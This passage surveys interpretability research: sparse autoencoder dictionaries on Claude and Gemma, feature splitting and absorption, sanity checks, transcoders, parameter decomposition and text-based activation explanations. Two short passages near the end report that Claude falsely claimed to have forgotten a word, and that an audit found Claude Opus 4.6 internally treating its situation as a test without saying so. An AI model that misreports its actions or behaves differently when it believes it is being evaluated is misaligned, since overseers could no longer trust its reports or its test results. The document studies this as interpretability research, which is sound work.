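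$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 - 2\Big(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The nearest centre has the largest value in the brackets, which is a weighted sum plus a bias. A TopK encoder with $K = 1$ can therefore sort points into exactly the same groups as k-means. If the single active entry can have any size, the groups become wedges fanning out from the origin, as *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) illustrates.

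When several entries can be active at once, a dictionary of $F$ entries can divide activation space into up to $2^F$ regions, one for each set of active entries. Budd and colleagues proved that giving each region its own centre and directions, much as the mixtures of Gaussian regions do, could rebuild the vectors more accurately. But coordinates in different regions would then be unrelated. A sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy so that each entry can keep the same meaning in every region.

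### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found readable dictionary entries in a one-layer language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Only 2% of the entries were inactive in the smallest dictionary, compared with about 65% in the largest.

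One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check such labels, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the entry, for each of four entries, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations fitted the labels very well. Weaker ones were less specific, and for the bridge entry they came from text about other bridges and other San Francisco sights. The bridge entry also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

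The researchers had chosen those four entries for their simple meanings, so a comparison of 100 random entries with 100 random units is better evidence about the dictionary as a whole. On average, the entries were significantly easier to interpret than the units. They were also not just copies of units, since 82% of a random sample of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer.

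A label that describes what activates an entry may not describe how the entry affects the model's output. The researchers therefore tried steering, which means holding an entry at a chosen value while the model runs. When they held the bridge entry at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A more informative test used an entry that responds to mistakes in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English. When the researchers raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the correct code would have produced.

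These results show that some entries affect behaviour in the way their labels suggest. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected successful examples and adjusted the steering strength by hand. The strengths they used were also far outside the normal range.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active entries.

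### Larger dictionaries split their entries

A sparse autoencoder requires choosing a dictionary size, much as k-means requires choosing the number of clusters. The smallest Claude dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Dividing an entry into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting. It can be useful, as when an entry for "bank" separates into investment banks and river banks. But Barez and colleagues warn that the new entries may also be narrow detectors of particular words.

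Splitting does not show that the network makes the finer distinctions. In an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. For every penalty strength they tried up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two entries. The training objective can therefore reward splitting even when the data contain no finer distinctions.

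The entries of a large dictionary may not be basic units either. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Many entries in the first dictionary therefore seem to be partly combinations of simpler ones. But Leask and colleagues analyzed only the directions in this test, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 uses the simpler parts.

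### General entries lose cases to specific ones

A dictionary can also leave gaps in a general entry. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied entries that seem to detect a word's first letter. Suppose one direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ means "starts with S" and another, $\mathbf{w}_2$, at right angles to it, means "the word is *short*". Both have length 1. A dictionary can rebuild the vectors perfectly in two ways:

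| | Separate entries | Absorbed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "S" entry | $\mathbf{w}_1$ | $\mathbf{w}_1$ |
| Direction of the "short" entry | $\mathbf{w}_2$ | $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$ |
| Activities for "sand" (S, short) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activities for "short" (S, short) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Penalty for "short", divided by $\lambda$ | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty because one longer direction replaces two. The "S" entry is then inactive on "short", so its label is wrong, and a reader would never find this error by looking at the entry's strongest examples. Superposition is not the cause, since the example has only two features and two dimensions. Absorption happens here because one feature implies the other and the training penalizes extra active entries.

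The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. Shi and colleagues describe an entry for words starting with S that generally worked well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not respond to "short", while another entry specific to that word did. Removing this second entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other entry had little effect. When the researchers first removed the part of the second entry's direction that encoded the letter, removing the entry no longer had that effect, so the entry had taken over information about the letter.

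Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption reached about 35% and tended to rise with dictionary size and sparsity. None of the published Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a linear classifier. The exact rates depend on cut-offs. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a rule for splitting under which an extra entry counts only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

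The Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries and requires each smaller one to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smaller dictionaries lack the more specific entries found in the larger ones, so their general entries have to cover those cases too. This reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B from 49% to 5%, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. However, the designers impose this hierarchy, and the network may not use it.

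### A second run gives a different dictionary

Like k-means, sparse autoencoders can give different results from different random starts. Barez and colleagues report that retraining with a new random seed often preserves fewer than half of the dictionary entries. Frequent, clear entries tend to return more reliably than rare ones. Leask and colleagues found better agreement between two dictionaries of 3,072 entries, where 94% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionary size and the rule for matching entries probably explain part of the difference.

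Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable entries individually had little effect and mostly responded to uncommon surface details of the text. But as a group, these entries occupied similar subspaces in each run. Two runs may therefore produce the same plane with different axes, as in the rotated codes of linear networks. If so, the plane would be sounder to interpret than either set of axes.

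### What the dictionary leaves out

The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A larger dictionary reduces this remainder slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share for a dictionary of $F$ entries as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for about a million. Its lower limit is 18.6%, but this is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the errors' size from the activation itself, and larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so the errors are not simply random noise.

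The part of the activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained can be important for the network's behavior. Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from dictionary entries and found that removing this part of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. But variance is a poor guide to importance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that a standard dictionary had a group of 593 entries around one direction with very high variance, though changing the activations along that direction barely affected the output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two entries there.

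### Dictionaries with random directions

If a dictionary has found real structure, it should do much better than one with random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them at a time. They then tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, could recover the directions.

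When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all for the most common features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another type explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, but good reconstruction did not show whether a dictionary had recovered them.

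The researchers then trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three kinds of control. One kept its directions fixed at random values. Another kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. The third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the paper's main comparisons:

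| Test | Trained dictionary | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the two accuracy tests. In the last test, a good edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while leaving its output for the language spoken there as French.

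The close scores come mainly from the control whose directions could change, and that control could learn more than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction. This is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

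The stricter controls did worse. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. This control matched a trained dictionary only in identifying a concept from one entry, where both scored 0.70 in one setting. That test is evidently too easy, because with so many entries, a few will separate almost any two categories by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

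Other tests separate learned structure from chance more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the activations of a chess-playing network and scored how well single entries identified properties of the board. The best dictionary scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. The dictionaries had therefore found something the network had learned, but linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98.

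### Uses that have held up

When someone already knows which concept to look for, a supervised method usually works better than a dictionary. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making Gemma models write about 500 given concepts, scoring each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and steering with dictionary entries scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the dictionary's results considerably by using labelled examples to choose the entries, but prompting remained better.

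Dictionaries are more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. They noticed that an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising that entry's activation to twice its normal maximum led Claude to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The researchers noted that they might not have thought to test for this concept in advance.

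The best-controlled example is an experiment by Marks and colleagues on removing a bias. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish two professions, using examples in which gender always matched profession. On balanced test data, its accuracy was 24.4% for the group it classified worst. The researchers identified 67 dictionary entries that influenced the decision, and a person examined them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy for that group to 76.0%, and retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 89.0%. Switching off 55 random entries instead left accuracy at 24.4%. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start reached 91.9%.

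The person needed readable entries but no examples in which gender and profession differed. Switching these entries off only had to remove the bias and keep the information about professions, so they did not have to be the network's true or only units. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, editing alone raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy only from 18.2% to 50.0%, though retraining brought it to 92.9%. Marks and colleagues did not compare their method with removing a single direction fitted to gender, the obvious choice for someone who already suspected that bias.

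## Decomposing the weights themselves

A dictionary can show that the word "princess" activates an entry for women in one layer and that an entry for female pronouns is active a few layers later, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. The weights may connect the two entries directly, or both entries may respond to something else in the sentence. Someone who wants to change the connection therefore doesn't know which weights to edit, and can't predict whether the connection will hold on unfamiliar text.

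### Transcoders

One response is to train a sparse stand-in for the layer that does the computing. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the vector $\mathbf{x}$ that enters a layer, it predicts the vector that comes out:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each entry reads one direction, $\mathbf{e}_i$, and writes another, $\mathbf{d}_i$. The dot product of one entry's write direction with a later entry's read direction shows how strongly the first entry can influence the later one. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry can write to several later layers.

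The drawback is that a transcoder has a different architecture from the layer it replaces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared layers of 3,072 units, which use a smooth nonlinearity, with transcoders of up to about 32,000 sparse ReLU entries. A transcoder that wide can compute things the original layer cannot, so it may produce the right outputs in a different way, as the two exclusive-or networks did. Transcoder entries also split as the dictionary grows, like those of sparse autoencoders.

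### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and splits its weights. In its current form, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

A rank-one part turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ into $(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$. It measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. Here is a small matrix with two such parts:

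$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the layer only ever receives multiples of two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Input | Output of first part | Output of second part | Output of whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

On each input, only one of the two parts affects the output. The 0 in the bottom left corner of the matrix is the sum of a 1 and a −1 that matter on different inputs, although it looks like a missing connection.

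One could also split the matrix into its two columns. Those parts also add up to the matrix, but both inputs would then need both of them. The four numbers in the matrix give no reason to prefer either split, so the choice depends on the inputs.

A matrix can also have more parts than its rank, which is the number of independent directions it can write. Take the three colour directions from the earlier example, which lie in a plane with dot products of −0.5. If each colour has a part that reads and writes its own direction, the three parts add up to

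$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which has a rank of only 2. On pure red, the ReLU readouts give red at 1.5 and the other colours at zero. Without the green and blue parts, red falls to 1 and the others stay at zero. Those parts are therefore removable if later layers need to know which colour it is, but not if they need to know how strong it is. Parameter decomposition tests removal by its effect on the model's final output for this reason.

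### Four requirements

Almost any matrix has endlessly many splits, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements.

The parts must add up to the original weights. A remainder term contains whatever the learned parts leave out, and training keeps this term small.

A separate network takes the model's activations as input and gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training pushes these importances down so that few parts matter on any one input.

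The unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. To test this, the researchers run each part at the strength

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, and a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The model's predictions should hardly change, whatever the values of $r$.

This is much stricter than switching off all the unimportant parts together. Removing two parts that cancel each other doesn't change the output, but removing only one of them does, so both count as important. The rule also discourages splitting a matrix into too many specialized parts. Suppose a matrix copies two-dimensional inputs unchanged, and the training data contain eight inputs whose directions are evenly spaced over half a turn. Eight parts, each tuned to one input, would need only one active part at a time,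 whereas an accurate description has two parts that are often both active. But the eight-part split fails the test because the output is four times too large when all eight parts are switched on.

Each part should also be simple. Having rank one helps, but two unrelated parts that write the same direction can still merge into one rank-one part, because $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}+\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_2^{\top} = \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2)^{\top}$. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a part did one job when the reading was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens a part is important for. Up to a constant, the penalty for a part that is fully important on $n$ tokens is $n\log_2(1+n)$. Two parts with three tokens each have a total penalty of 12, while a merged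 part with six tokens has a penalty of 16.8.

### From attributions to an adversary

The method went through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, introduced sparsely used parts that sum to the network's weights. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 parts for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from mid-2025, used rank-one parts instead, which need at most 3,840 numbers each in that model, and tested importances by choosing $r$ at random. The experiments in both papers mainly used toy models. Other researchers applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small.

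Random values of $r$ rarely include the most damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 version, therefore uses gradient ascent to search for values of $r$ that do the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand them.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on ordinary text. They split 24 matrices into at most 38,912 parts, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, fewer than the matrices' combined maximum rank of 18,432, and an average token needed 205 of them. The second layer's query matrix used only 15 parts, though its rank could be as high as 768.

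The network that assigns the importances has roughly 540 million weights, based on its published dimensions. That is about eight times as many as the model it helps to describe, which makes the removal tests even more important.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on its parts, without the remainder term. The last column gives the share of the original training the model had completed when it reached the same error.

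| Parts in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every part with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every part with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts does more harm than leaving them at random strengths, so together they still contribute something. For comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the share also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

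The adversary found larger gaps. The researchers measured the gap between the predictions and the original model's with the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. The decomposition therefore meets the third requirement only against a weak adversary.

When each method was trained in its usual way, the parts lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active elements, under all three ways the researchers counted those elements. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained and tested on the same objectives. The parts still did about equally well on several objectives, whereas transcoders did well mainly on the one they had been trained on.

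To measure interpretability, the researchers tested whether a language model could recognize when a part mattered. They gave it several passages on which the part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The test did not measure what the part does. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

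The clearest difference was in splitting. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. The number of active transcoder entries, however, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. With clustering methods and sparse autoencoders, the user has to choose the number of groups or entries, so a count that stays nearly the same however many parts are available is good evidence that the parts reflect something in the weights. This evidence comes from one small language model, though the researchers report the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller model trained on simple stories.

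### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer decides where to look by scoring earlier tokens. Each of its heads compares a query vector from the current token, $\mathbf{x}_t$, with a key vector from an earlier one, $\mathbf{x}_s$. If both matrices are sums of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)\,\big(\mathbf{u}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}'_{c'}\big)\,(\mathbf{v}'_{c'}\cdot\mathbf{x}_s)$$

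Here $\mathbf{u}_c$ and $\mathbf{v}_c$ belong to the query part, and the primed vectors belong to the key part. The middle factor differs between heads and, in this model, also depends on the distance between the tokens. The second layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which make 720 pairs.

One pair of query and key parts makes the layer attend to recent tokens. The query part is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing other query parts had almost no effect. The behavior is therefore spread across heads, even though the layer has an obvious candidate for the single "previous token head" that researchers usually look for. The heads seem to copy different information from the previous token, although the evidence for that is weaker.

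The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words. Some heads use this pair to find a nearby boundary, and one uses it to attend much further back.

A third case shows why a part's activity can mislead. One query part responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". It also responds to the "is" in "she is", but no key matches it there, so the response has no effect. The detector is also crude, since a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

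### Six parts or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". In one of two searches for the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues switched the other parts off and found a circuit of six. Four of them send the next position the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

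The six-part circuit is short and makes sense, but the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore the discarded parts in a damaging combination. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but the model also has to suppress other continuations, and the short circuit omits the parts that do this. Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers can mislead in a similar way.

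Nobody has fully explained the 150 parts. Choosing parts for a particular answer also adds information, because the 150 parts alone give "her" a probability of 1.000, far higher than the full model does.

The corresponding search for "The prince lost his crown" kept 160 parts, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. Its six-part circuit responds to men more often than to women but is less specific to one sex. When the researchers ran the princess sentence on those six parts, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore predict male pronouns by default and use separate parts to override that default.

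### Editing one part by hand

If a part's label is correct, changing the part should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose a part that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiling face, and tried to make the model predict "o" next, turning every emoticon into a surprised face. They kept the part's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score for "o". A colon in ordinary text hardly activates the part, so most other predictions should stay the same.

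The edit worked, with some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because the model has several parts used almost only for emoticons.

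### What the parts leave open

The decomposed model is tiny by current standards, and how much compute it would take to decompose a larger one is unknown. The circuits are graphs that show only how strongly one part influences another on a given sentence. One can't calculate the model's output from these graphs, because they reduce each nonlinear step to a single number. A full explanation would have to describe how the parts combine inside the nonlinearities.

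A language model may also have no distinct mechanisms to find. The method assumes that a network uses different parts of its weights on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling the results the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The steady number of parts supports the idea that they do, but the failures under stronger attack are a reason not to treat this particular list of parts as final.

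However, more robustness isn't always better. A strong enough adversary can change the output by adding up many tiny effects from weights that play no real role on an input. The researchers have no settled rule for how much of this a good decomposition should withstand.

### Connections without a purpose

Those tiny effects result from superposition. Suppose a layer stores red, green and blue in a plane as before, and one part reads red and activates a red detector with a strength of 1. Because the directions overlap, the same weights also connect both green and blue to the red detector with a strength of −0.5. A table of the connections between features would list all three, although the layer needs only the one from red.

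Anthropic researchers studied such connections in 2025, calling them interference weights. A network can often tolerate them, like other interference, but they make its weights hard to read. A layer that connects 10,000 features to 10,000 others has 100 million possible connections, and overlap can make nearly all of them nonzero. We can't pick out the useful ones by size alone, since a useful connection of 0.3 is smaller in magnitude than the accidental −0.5.

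### Layers whose weights have a standard form

Another approach changes the nonlinearity so that the weights are easier to analyse. A unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums instead of passing one through a curve. Any output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write with a single symmetric matrix $B$ and split into eigenvectors:

$$y = \mathbf{x}^{\top}B\,\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

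The eigenvectors $\mathbf{q}_i$ are orthogonal, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly the squared projection of the input onto $\mathbf{q}_i$ raises or lowers the output. Pearce and colleagues analyse the weights of bilinear layers in this way.

Exclusive-or needs only one such unit. With 1 for "on" and −1 for "off", the output $-x_1x_2$ is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Its two eigenvectors point along the difference and the sum of the inputs:

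$$-x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$$

The ReLU networks that learned exclusive-or fell into two families, one responding only to the difference and the other only to the sum. Here both the difference and the sum appear, with opposite signs.

The matrix $B$ also removes much of the ambiguity caused by parameter symmetries. Reordering the hidden units, rescaling them or adding pairs that cancel leaves $B$ unchanged, because the function of a single bilinear layer determines $B$ completely. The eigenvectors are also fixed, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are equal. But this only helps with networks built from bilinear layers. Stacking two of them gives products of four inputs, which a single matrix of this kind can't describe.

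### Whether the units were readable all along

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the need for learned parts and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The essay comes from Goodfire, a company where several of the decomposition researchers also work. The last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that shaped the field's views, seemed to have almost no interpretable units. Cammarata attributes this to problems in its architecture and to weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's units are easy to interpret.

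If this holds widely, one could study a network's own units without training anything else. The essay calls it a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with up to trillions of weights. The reported gain in readability from changing the architecture fits the earlier evidence that hidden codes depend on such choices. But people can find a theme in the examples that most strongly activate even a random direction, so the result depends on how one decides that a unit is interpretable. A list of what activates each unit also wouldn't explain how the weights produce one set of units from the previous one, which is the question that began this section.

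### From mechanisms to text

Some of the largest research teams no longer treat a complete account of the weights as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution it could measure. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change by Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

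One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from what the models write. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Investigating unwanted behaviour also often depends on knowing what a model was representing when it acted, which means examining its activations rather than its weights.

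Some newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and other methods supported this finding.

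The training rewards rebuilding the vector accurately, not producing true or readable descriptions. The text is therefore a learned code between two networks, and in principle many codes could work, just as many hidden codes give the same outputs. Starting both networks as copies of a language model favours ordinary English. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, but a readable description can still be wrong about the vector.

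A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by clustering each layer's activations, fitting a separate lens to each cluster and combining the results with learned weights. These weights mostly discarded the clusters that gave poor readings, and the final tool is again a single linear map for each layer.
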